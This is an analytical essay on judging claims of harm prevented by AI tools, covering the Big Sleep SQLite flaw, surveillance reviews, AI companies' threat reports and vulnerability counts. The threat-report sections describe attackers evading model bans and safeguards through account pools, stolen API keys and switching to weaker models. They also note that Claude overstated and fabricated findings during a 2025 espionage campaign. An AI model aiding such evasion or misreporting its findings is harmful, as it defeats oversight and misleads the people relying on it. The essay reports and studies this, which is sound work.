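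Some technical details came out later, in an advisory that Google published on 25 August and that Coopersmith (2025) quoted in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list. When a query involves more than 32,767 columns, a counter overflows and becomes negative, and the program then reads and writes memory that it shouldn't touch. So this flaw is as certain to exist as the first one. The quoted text doesn't mention attackers.

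MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the official catalogue entry, lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The credit passes a hoop test for the agent's involvement, since its absence would have cast doubt on that involvement. But Google supplied the credit and, unlike in 2024, has not published the agent's working, so outsiders can't judge how much of the search the agent did.

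The word "critical" is also doubtful. Google's own score in the catalogue entry is 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. The software company Red Hat, in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965*, rated the flaw "Important rather than Critical" because the conditions for triggering it are fairly constrained. SQLite's developers say that an attacker would first need a way to run database commands of their own choosing, which few real applications allow. (The developers have their own reasons to play down flaws in SQLite.)

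The claim that attackers were about to use the flaw passes the hoop test, because the flaw could in principle serve an attack. The smoking gun would be a file or log from the attackers that triggers this exact overflow. Google may have one, but outsiders have only its word. Its word is some evidence, because a company that invented an attack would risk exposure by its own staff. But the consistent statements from Google's executives and spokesperson count as roughly one witness, since they all come from the same company.

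SecurityWeek knew of no reports of anyone exploiting a SQLite flaw in the wild, and found no SQLite flaws in the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws, which is incomplete. This is a reason to start with some doubt about any story of an imminent SQLite attack. But the lack of victims in this case has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because there would be no victims whether an attack was foiled or never planned.

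The claim that the agent foiled the attack depends on what Google's staff would have done without it. Joyce (2025), Google's vice president for threat intelligence, says in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. The agent therefore added speed, and nobody has published a measurement of how much. The attackers could also have turned to another flaw, or kept using this one against programs that still contained the old code. The catalogue entry lists Siemens industrial products that needed their own updates.

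Together the two cases justify the claim that by late 2024 an AI agent could find a real and probably exploitable flaw in well-tested software, and that by mid-2025, according to Google, one could help an analyst identify a flaw from partial clues. They don't show how often agents succeed, because the announcement would have been the same after one success in ten attempts or one in ten thousand. Even a large count of AI-found flaws doesn't give a success rate without the number of attempts.

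Net benefit is even harder to establish, partly because attackers can use similar tools. In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found an attack tool for an unknown flaw that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. It said its discovery "may have prevented" a wide-scale attack, a more cautious claim than it made in 2025. If Google is right about how the attacker worked, this one case proves that attackers can use AI in this way, but it doesn't show how often they do.

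## Reviews that reopened the cases

Google asked the public to trust its claim that Big Sleep had foiled an attack, because the evidence was secret. Surveillance agencies regularly ask for the same trust, but reviewers with security clearance have examined two sets of their success stories and asked whether the agencies could have got each result another way. In 2014, American reviewers found that a phone-records programme had made almost no difference. In 2016, British reviewers found a proven case for three of the four powers they examined.

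### How 54 cases became 54 foiled attacks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed two programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Under Section 702 of a separate surveillance law, it collected the contents of calls and emails of foreigners abroad.

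ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, traced the government's defence of the programmes in *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013). On 18 June the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the programmes had provided "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events". A week later he made a weaker claim, that the programmes had contributed to the agency's understanding in 54 cases and helped to disrupt plots in many of them. In July he showed a conference a slide that read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED", but said that 42 of the 54 were plots and the other 12 involved people giving material support to terrorism.

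Politicians mostly repeated the slide's claims. Representative Joe Heck credited Section 215 alone with thwarting 54 plots against the United States, and Representative James Lankford told a town hall that the phone records had interrupted 54 plots inside the country. The official sheet, *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection*, lists only 13 of them in the US, with 25 in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa. On television, the host Bob Schieffer gave the number as 56.

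The most important detail lost was which programme had done what. At a hearing on 31 July, the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, spoke of 54 disrupted plots over the life of "these two programs". When Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether Section 215 had been critical to all 54, Inglis answered "No, sir", according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Confirms Dragnet Phone Records Collection*. Leahy, who had read the classified list, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it did not show that Section 215 had helped to thwart even several plots. In October Alexander agreed with him that the 54 were not all plots.

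Only 12 of the 54 cases involved Section 215, and Alexander said that Section 702 had supplied the first tip in about half of the 54. Crediting the two programs jointly with all 54 cases therefore gave a misleading impression of how much Section 215 had contributed.

### What the phone records added

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) reviewed the 12 cases. The Board is an independent agency with five members, at most three of them from one party. Its members received classified briefings, watched the NSA demonstrate the system and sent the agencies follow-up questions. They let the agencies check the facts in the draft but did not show them the conclusions.

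The Board first considered what the government could have done without the programme. It could have demanded a suspicious number's records from the phone company, using a subpoena or a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. That might take days or longer. The NSA kept records for five years, but companies had to keep them for only 18 months. A normal request revealed only a number's direct contacts, while the NSA could also trace the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. The bulk programme was therefore faster and covered a longer period and more people, and the Board looked for cases in which any of these advantages had mattered.

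The best-known case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the US asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and agents followed him to New York. When he learned that they were watching him, he and his associates gave up the plan. The phone records provided a previously unknown number for an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about him and his link to Zazi. Getting the number quickly made no visible difference either, since the authorities didn't arrest Medunjanin until the following January.

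In five other cases, the NSA's phone numbers only matched what the FBI had found independently. One case concerned a supposed plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The Board questioned the tool but not the plot, writing that all the men involved were convicted for their roles in it. ProPublica had reported that nobody was charged over a planned attack, and that a contact in Yemen had torn up one man's report on the target. If that is right, there would probably have been no bombing, regardless of which tool was used to find the men.

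The programme's strongest case was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a Somali number associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab and found an indirect link to a number in San Diego. The FBI traced it to Moalin, reopened an old investigation, and found that he and three others were sending money to the group. A court convicted all four in 2013. The Oversight Board thought agents might well have noticed him anyway, because his number already appeared in other open investigations. It also doubted that finding a link to one known Somali number required everyone's records, though it accepted that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to succeed. The Board's judgement is most open to dispute in this case, because the link was indirect and the bulk database was best at following contacts of contacts.

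The Board sorted the 12 cases by the kind of value they showed. Some cases count more than once:

| Kind of value | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts ("negative reporting") | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Ranking leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
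| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

It found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation.

All of these cases came from the government's own list. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, by the Washington think tank New America, instead examined 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups whom US prosecutors had charged with terrorism since 2001. The phone records helped to start at most 1.8% of these cases, or four people. Moalin had three co-defendants, so all four may be from his case. The FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before it tapped his phone, which weakens the argument that the database was needed for speed.

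Unlike the government's list, New America's count has a denominator. But for 28% of the people, public records did not show what had started the investigation, and the count leaves out most plots abroad because it covers people charged in the US.

### Is a foiled plot too narrow a measure?

Two Board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed shutting the programme down. Cook thought her colleagues had treated preventing a specific attack as the most important, and possibly the only, measure of value. A tool can also help investigators decide whom to pursue first, confirm intelligence from other sources, or give them "peace of mind".

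The Board had counted benefits like these, as the table shows. Where the records confirmed details, it said the FBI generally had the information already. Its answer on the five cases of negative reporting was weaker, because it named no other way to get the same reassurance. It argued instead that this reassurance was a doubtful reason to collect everyone's call records. That judgement about privacy doesn't establish what investigators would have done in those five cases without the programme.

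Brand argued that a preventive tool may not prove useful until the next large plot, when analysts need years of records at once. Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance. The Board replied that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, on the New York subway, a Christmas Day flight and Times Square. Three misses are weak evidence, because a tool that caught 63% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of missing three in a row. They rule out only a very effective tool.

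Brand also cited the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man who later became one of the hijackers, without knowing that he was in San Diego. Officials said that a database of phone records would have revealed his location. The Board examined this hypothetical success the same way it examined the real ones. The NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for all calls to it. The CIA also knew that the man had a US visa and did not tell the FBI.

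Cook and Brand dissented, but they differed from the majority mainly over what to do while the evidence was thin. Cook accepted that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. She wanted agencies to measure each tool's value against their other tools, and Brand wanted regular formal reviews of the programme's incremental benefit. The Board's chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the burden of proof lay with the government (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Congress later ended the bulk collection through the USA FREEDOM Act and had the government query records held by the phone companies instead.

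### The British review

In 2016 the British Parliament was debating a bill that covered four "bulk" powers, which let agencies collect large amounts of data, much of it about people who are not targets. The powers were intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records of communications, hacking equipment on a large scale, and holding large datasets about individuals. The government asked David Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether the powers worked. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) also considered whether less intrusive methods could have produced the same results. He left Parliament to decide whether the powers were desirable.

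Anderson's team included a former technology director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency, and a barrister with experience of challenging secret evidence on behalf of suspects. They examined some 60 case studies and questioned about 85 officials. Anderson put the agencies to "strict proof" of their claims. He also asked for all their internal documents about the powers' usefulness, including any that would hurt their case. The agencies told him the request was unprecedented, then handed over a large quantity of documents without redactions.

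One case was a kidnapping in Afghanistan. GCHQ located the hostages within 72 hours from communications records, then learned from the content of messages that their lives were in immediate danger, and a military team rescued them. Anderson asked why GCHQ couldn't have used a warrant aimed at particular phones, and accepted that this was not practicable there. He concluded that without bulk interception, one or more hostages would very probably have died before a rescue. In another case, GCHQ had to sort about 1,600 leads after terrorist attacks in France, and requests to foreign phone and internet companies would have taken far too long.

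Access to the secret files sometimes changed the answer. Liberty, a civil liberties group, argued from the government's public summaries that analysts could have found one group of extremists by starting with a known suspect and following his contacts. Anderson could see from the files that the extremists were switching between different means of communication, which the summaries left out. Following contacts within a single means of communication would not have led to the email address that mattered. In the files on a child sexual exploitation case, GCHQ accepted that targeted requests to companies would have produced some of the same results, though less complete ones.

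Anderson found a proven case for three of the powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for bulk hacking, which the agencies had not yet used. He also reported that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting relied on data from bulk interception. That figure measures how much GCHQ uses bulk interception, not how much GCHQ would lose without it.

The biggest gap in Anderson's evidence was the failure rate. Managers said that when a search didn't answer the question, analysts ran more searches until one did. Anderson had the impression that the agencies saw no need to measure how often interception failed because they thought it was obviously useful. American agencies had a similar gap, and in a later report on Section 702 the Oversight Board urged them to develop a method for assessing the effectiveness and relative value of their programmes, according to Common Dreams (2015).

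Liberty (2021) objected that the review was too short and its team too close to the state. Security clearance can take six months and Anderson had much less time than that, so he could recruit only people who were already cleared, many of whom had worked for state institutions. Liberty also complained that he had not tested whether the powers were necessary.

The objection about time has some merit. The team received 13 case studies on bulk interception but could question the staff involved and see the documents for only nine, although team members knew two of the others from earlier work. The objection about independence is harder to settle. Anderson said he couldn't have challenged GCHQ's staff on technical points without someone who knew its systems. That is probably true, but a former insider may still share the agency's assumptions.

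Liberty was partly right about necessity. Anderson tested alternatives within each case, including some that Liberty had proposed. But he declined to ask whether the government's money would do more good if spent on, for example, armed police, because that was a political decision and he had no evidence about the costs. He also answered Liberty's suggestion of stronger computer security by citing one attack that existing defences had failed to stop, which doesn't show how many other attacks better defences would prevent.

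### Why the results differed

The two reviews mostly reached opposite results because they examined different tools. Anderson noted that two reviews had found the American phone-records programme of very limited use, and he didn't defend it. He argued that the British power to acquire records was different, and thought bulk interception was much closer to Section 702, which the Oversight Board had found valuable.

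The Board and Anderson also used different standards. The Board asked whether a programme had changed an outcome and whether the gain was worth the loss of privacy. Anderson asked whether a power had made "a significant contribution" to identifying, understanding or acting on a threat. Some of the 12 American cases might have met that standard, because adding a detail can be a significant contribution. Most would still have failed his other test, which was about alternatives.

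### Auditing a success story

Between them the reviews suggest a procedure that would also work for a hospital's sepsis alert, or for the threat reports that AI companies now publish:

1. Get the full file. The public knew about four of the Board's 12 cases, and the British government's published case for the powers had 19 examples against Anderson's 60 or so. Ask for the failures as well.
2. Get access to the secrets, including records from the time of the events and the staff who worked on them.
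3. Name the alternative. "Ordinary police work" is too vague to test, but a request to one phone company about one number is specific enough.
4. Work out how long the alternative would have taken, what it would have cost, and whether the delay mattered. Waiting for the spring tax check on the roofer would have cost the benefits agency some money, but a few days' delay could have killed the hostages in Afghanistan.
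5. Give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the answer. The agency can correct the facts, but should not edit the conclusions.

Reviewers can rarely answer yes or no for a single case, so they could give a probability instead. Let q be the chance that the alternative would have achieved the same result in time. The tool's marginal contribution to that case is then 1 − q, and its contribution to the whole file is the sum of 1 − q over all the cases. Suppose the reviewers of the benefits agency's five fraud stories put q at 90%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 40%. The detector's contribution is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.5 catches.

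Neither review published numbers like these, and they would be hard to get right because everyone involved knows how the case ended. Once the FBI knew about Moalin, the other paths to him were easy to see. Hindsight can also favour the tool, since analysts who solved a case with it may struggle to imagine solving it any other way. A fairer test would be to give a second team the case file as it stood before the tool's output arrived and see how far they get. That is feasible with a fraud claim or a software flaw, but not with a kidnapping, where the situation changes while the second team is working.

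An audit is also limited to the cases the agency chose, and the effect depends on the result. Officials compiled the 54 cases to defend the programmes, so they had good reason to include their best examples. If the phone records made little difference in the 12 cases officials chose, they probably made even less in the cases left out, unless officials overlooked some good ones. The agencies also selected Anderson's case studies, so his positive finding doesn't extend to unseen cases in the same way.

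## Threat reports and savings figures from companies and governments

Reviewers with clearance can open each case and ask what would have happened without the AI tool, but most readers get only a total, such as the amount of fraud prevented or the number of operations disrupted. The amount is usually calculated by multiplying the number of cases the tool blocked by an average loss. Suppose a bank's AI system blocks 1,000 payments in a year, averaging £10,000 each, and the bank announces that AI prevented £10 million of fraud.

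### From the claim to an estimate

A better estimate needs three more numbers, each between 0 and 1:

prevented harm = N × h × p × a × s

N is the number of blocked cases, h is the harm per case, and p is the chance that the harm would have happened without any intervention. The AI's share, a, is the fraction of that harm that existing staff and tools would have let through. The last factor, s, is the fraction not lost to displacement, which is harm that moves elsewhere or happens when someone retries after a block.

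Say that p is 0.6, because some of the blocked payments were honest and some of the frauds would have collapsed anyway. The bank's older rules would have caught 60% of the rest, so a is 0.4. Half of the remaining fraudsters got the money by another route, perhaps through an account at a different bank, so s is 0.5. The estimate is then

£10 million × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = £1.2 million

The factor a is the average of the 1 − q values from a case-by-case audit, where q is the chance that the alternative would have worked in time. The average should be weighted by money, but a bank could easily weight all cases equally by mistake. Suppose 900 of the payments were for £1,000 and 100 were for £91,000, which still totals £10 million. Staff already check large payments carefully, so the AI's share is 4% for those and 44% for the small ones. The average across the 1,000 cases is 40%, as before, but weighted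 by money it is only 7.6%, which lowers the estimate to £228,000.

The factors are also guesses. If p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, a from 0.2 to 0.6 and s from 0.25 to 0.75, the answer lies between £200,000 and £3.6 million. A bank that published this range would at least show which guess matters most. The formula leaves out fraud that the system deterred, which would raise the total, and the trouble it caused honest customers, which would lower it. The same formula applies to counts of AI-found software flaws and to companies' claims about the monitors they run on their own models.

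### What "disrupted" means

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish reports on people who misuse their models. The companies seldom put a sum of money on the harm they prevented. They say that they "disrupted" an operation, which many readers will take to mean that they stopped it. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, disrupting an operation means banning the accounts involved. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), Google likewise says that it mitigates misuse of its Gemini models by disabling malicious accounts.

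A company can ban an account at any point in an operation. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic removed the agency's account before the sites had built a real audience.

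In another case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. He targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. He took about 140,000 records from a platform that manages political campaigns, some of which included people's political opinions. He also built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says that it disrupted this campaign too, but the ban could only have prevented what he would have done next. So the number of disrupted operations in a threat report is the number that the company found, whether or not most of the harm had already happened.

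Anthropic says the cases it chose "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. It describes nine influence operations, meaning covert attempts to manipulate public opinion, and doesn't say how many others it found. As with the benefits agency's five frauds, nine cases from an unknown total are very little evidence of how often the detection works.

### How much the model was helping

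How much a company achieves by banning an attacker depends on how much its model was contributing to the attack. An attacker who used the model only to correct his spelling will hardly be slowed by losing it. Anthropic calls this contribution "uplift", defines it as how much more harm was caused with AI than would have been caused without it, and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. Few threat reports make this counterfactual comparison so directly.

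OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads, and had never before disrupted one at that level. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content.

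The campaign's public face was a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT for more than clerical work, since they made fake leaked documents with it. Still, a reader who saw only the Category Five rating would greatly overestimate how much the ban took away from the operators.

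OpenAI came close to a controlled comparison in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. A user linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar had asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. If so, cutting off the user's access to ChatGPT while the large account stays online removes only a small part of the harm.

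Much of what the companies know about impact comes from the attackers, who have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian operators were writing to a superior whom they presumably wanted to impress, so their reports are success stories too. The February report also describes a romance scam, run from Cambodia, whose workers pasted their records into ChatGPT. The records suggested that they might be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could have multiplied the daily takings by 365 and claimed to have prevented millions of dollars of fraud, but it instead warned that it could not verify the scammers' claims.

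### Accounts not caught and users who moved

In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators also had Chinese models running on their own machines.

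The refusal is a success if it is counted as a blocked case, but s in the formula is close to zero because the campaign happened anyway. The harm per case was also small, since the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views and the most popular meme on one art site had 108. OpenAI published this evidence itself, but could do so only because the user came back. If he had taken the status report to another company, the refusal would have looked like a complete success.

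Other cases of displacement have also come to light because a company happened to see the next attempt. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning for training its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, because the safeguards were degrading its attempts to extract cyber capabilities. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

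In the Zhipu case, Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, since a determined user with plenty of money stopped trying. But part of the harm moved to another Anthropic product, so a count of attempts blocked on Fable would overstate what Anthropic prevented overall.

Attackers also prepare for bans. Google found Chinese hackers using software that pools accounts from Gemini, Claude and OpenAI, and others trying out a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a paying customer's software use a model, and ran his own scanner to search the internet for more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a likely Russian operation had returned after an earlier ban, and that a growing number of attackers seemed to be using several models.

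Displacement is not necessarily total. Opening a new account takes time and money, the replacement model may be worse, and some people give up. To estimate s, a company would need to know what share of banned users return, and several companies would have to compare records to find those who moved to another service.

The companies reveal even less about recall, the share of real misuse that they catch. Anthropic says that it cannot observe an influence operation once the operation is live. It also says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and notes that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful tasks. The safeguards are probably part of the explanation, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had evaded detection, so the lack of findings is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

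Outside tips offer a way to estimate recall. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. If outsiders report twenty operations in a year and the company had already found five of them, its recall on operations of that sort would be about 25%. This estimate is rough, because operations that outsiders notice may be easier or harder for the company to detect than the rest. It requires no new data beyond a record of who found each operation first.

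### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most disputed of these reports is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected attackers using Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded (The Hacker News, 2025). Anthropic banned the accounts and added defences to flag similar attacks. It said with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and that the AI had done most of the work with little human involvement. It also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up.

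Security specialists soon complained that they couldn't check the claims. Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own records. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the publication "90% Flex 10% Value".

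The missing indicators matter more than Beaumont's other complaint, that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques. Without the indicators, a company that suspected it was one of the 30 targets could not confirm it from the report, and outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were. The complaint about techniques concerns how much the AI helped the attackers, not whether the attack happened. If they could have done the same with ordinary tools, they would have lost little when Anthropic banned them.

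Anthropic's September 2026 report is a partial reply. The company accepts that the attacks it has seen are familiar and that none relied on an entirely novel technique. But it argues that attacks now take less labor and time, because AI does work that used to require teams of skilled people, and some break-ins take only two or three hours. The report also includes indicators of compromise for several of the newer operations, which are useful to defenders but do not help confirm the 2025 campaign.

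Other companies have since supplied some corroboration. Google's May report describes suspected Chinese hackers using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm, with little human oversight. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a method involving hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. The general claim that AI agents can run large parts of a cyberattack no longer depends on one company, although the particular claims about who ran the 2025 campaign and how little the humans did still depend on one.

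The published information is not enough to calculate how much harm the ban prevented. Some of the break-ins had already succeeded, and a state-backed group could probably get another model or go back to ordinary tools. Anthropic says the way of working it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Still, the ban may well have set this group back by weeks, which could matter a great deal to the organisations it planned to attack next.

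### Two governments' savings

Governments are more willing than companies to publish savings figures. In October 2024 the US Treasury announced that in the 2024 fiscal year it had prevented or recovered over $4 billion of fraud and improper payments, up from $652.7 million the year before. Improper payments include honest mistakes. The announcement's title mentioned machine learning, but the Treasury attributed only one item in the breakdown to it, $1 billion recovered by identifying cheque fraud faster. Another $2.5 billion came from picking out high-risk transactions, $500 million from wider risk-based screening and $180 million from changes to payment schedules. Crediting AI with the whole $4 billion repeats the mistake of the politicians who credited the phone records with stopping all 54 plots.

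The $1 billion is a firmer figure than the bank's £10 million because it is money recovered. The fraud had certainly happened, so p is 1, and recovered money stays recovered even if the thief tries again. But a is still uncertain, because the Treasury could reclaim money on forged cheques long before it used machine learning. If the older procedures would have recovered $600 million, the AI added $400 million.

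A comparison with the previous year doesn't settle this either. The Treasury recovered $375 million with the same process in the 2023 fiscal year, so the tool was in use throughout the rise to $1 billion. Cheque fraud had also been increasing sharply since the pandemic, which gave any tool more to recover.

The British figure is harder to connect to AI. In September 2025 the Cabinet Office announced that the government had recovered a record £480 million in the year from April 2024, including £186 million related to pandemic fraud. The same announcement promoted the Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator, an AI tool that scans new policies for weaknesses that fraudsters could exploit. The tool might prevent a good deal of fraud in future schemes, but it can't have recovered money that people took through pandemic loans years earlier. Comparing records held by different departments more likely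 explains much of the total.

To check either figure, an auditor could start by sampling the recovered cases and determining when the older procedures would have flagged them. This would give a direct estimate of *a*, which neither announcement included.

### What a case passes through before publication

A case of misuse has to get through several filters before the public reads about it.

A company must detect attackers before it can report on them, and careless attackers are easier to detect. Some of the scammers OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". If there are 1,000 careless attackers and 1,000 careful ones, and a company catches half of the careless and 5% of the careful, then 91% of its 550 cases will involve careless attackers. Its investigators could easily get the impression that most attackers are amateurs.

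Lawyers presumably remove some of the remaining cases, such as those where a public accusation might bring a lawsuit or disturb a police investigation. Companies leave out more because a detailed account of how they caught someone would help others avoid detection. Anthropic kept some details of a network of fake dating apps out of its report and gave them directly to Apple and Google.

A company that selects cases for novelty will leave out ordinary phishing emails, so the attackers in its reports look more inventive than attackers in general. Detection has the opposite effect, making them look clumsier. Readers can't correct for both biases without knowing how strong each one is.

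The companies that publish threat reports also have a commercial interest in what they report. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the November 2026 edition of the company's threat tracker and promoted its AI Threat Defense product. In June OpenAI, which needs data centres, had published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about accounts, probably in China, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when its September report came out, and the report devotes a long section to Chinese competitors copying Claude. WDBO noted that an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation two days before the report, over concerns about how AI companies were behaving.

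These interests don't make the cases false, and a company can also have reasons not to publish them. Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed announcing that Russian spies used its product. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that OpenAI gave the data-centre campaign a Category One rating, the lowest on the scale. A company trying only to discredit opponents of data centres would have had little reason to include that rating.

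### What the reports are for

The best defence of threat reports is that they are meant to share information about threats, not to measure prevented harm. Anthropic says it wants to help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms, and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. A single true case is enough for that purpose, and it makes sense to favour novel cases because defenders already know about the typical ones. The lack of a denominator is therefore not a serious flaw in such a report.

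Publication may even reduce displacement. If one company shares what it knows about a banned user, others can refuse that user too, and s goes up for all of them. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating-app operation, which had been using their models alongside Claude. An estimate based on one company's bans would miss this benefit.

The defence holds as long as the reports serve as warnings, which is also why the missing indicators in November 2025 were a real fault. It doesn't cover a company or minister who cites the same cases to show that the safeguards work. Anthropic comes close to this when it says that its systems often let it disrupt influence operations before they get off the ground. It adds that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, and that some operations ended before they could build an audience. But influence operations often fail without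 an AI company intervening. OpenAI found that the campaign against Takaichi, which ran without ChatGPT, had almost no audience either. To show that the bans made a difference, a company would have to compare the banned operations with similar ones that nobody banned.

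## Counting the software flaws that AI finds

Software flaws leave better evidence than foiled influence operations. Anyone with the code can check whether a flaw is real, the fix appears in a later version, and many flaws get a numbered public record. A company using AI to find flaws can therefore publish a denominator that outsiders can partly check. Anthropic has done this for one part of its largest programme.

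Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about fifty partners, who build and maintain software that much of the internet depends on, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's staff also used Mythos and other Claude models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The company publishes running totals only for the open-source scanning.

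### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by one of six outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | |
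| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

These numbers don't quite form a funnel in which each is drawn from the one above. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without any check by an outside firm, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. The other 1,862 came through the firms. Some of the remaining 4,147 confirmed findings turned out to be known already, and others are waiting because nobody has had time to report them. Dividing 629 patches by 6,009 confirmed findings would therefore mix findings that the firms checked with findings they didn't.

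The patch rate also depends on the denominator, at 12.4% of the reports but only 1.7% of the candidates. The lower figure mostly reflects how fast people can check candidates, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step, so it is a poor measure of how good the model is.

Even the 12.4% is hard to interpret, because many of the reports are recent. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. A fairer measure would follow those 1,596 flaws and ask how many have a patch by now. The totals don't reveal that, but they do set a limit. If every one of the 629 patches fixed a flaw from the May group, the share would be 39%, and it must be lower if maintainers have patched anything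 reported since. (Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its counts, which could raise the limit a little.)

### What counts as a true positive

The 94.2% precision applies only to the 6,376 candidates that the firms reviewed. Precision among the other 31,590 could be higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be the same, because Anthropic sends the firms the findings that look most serious first.

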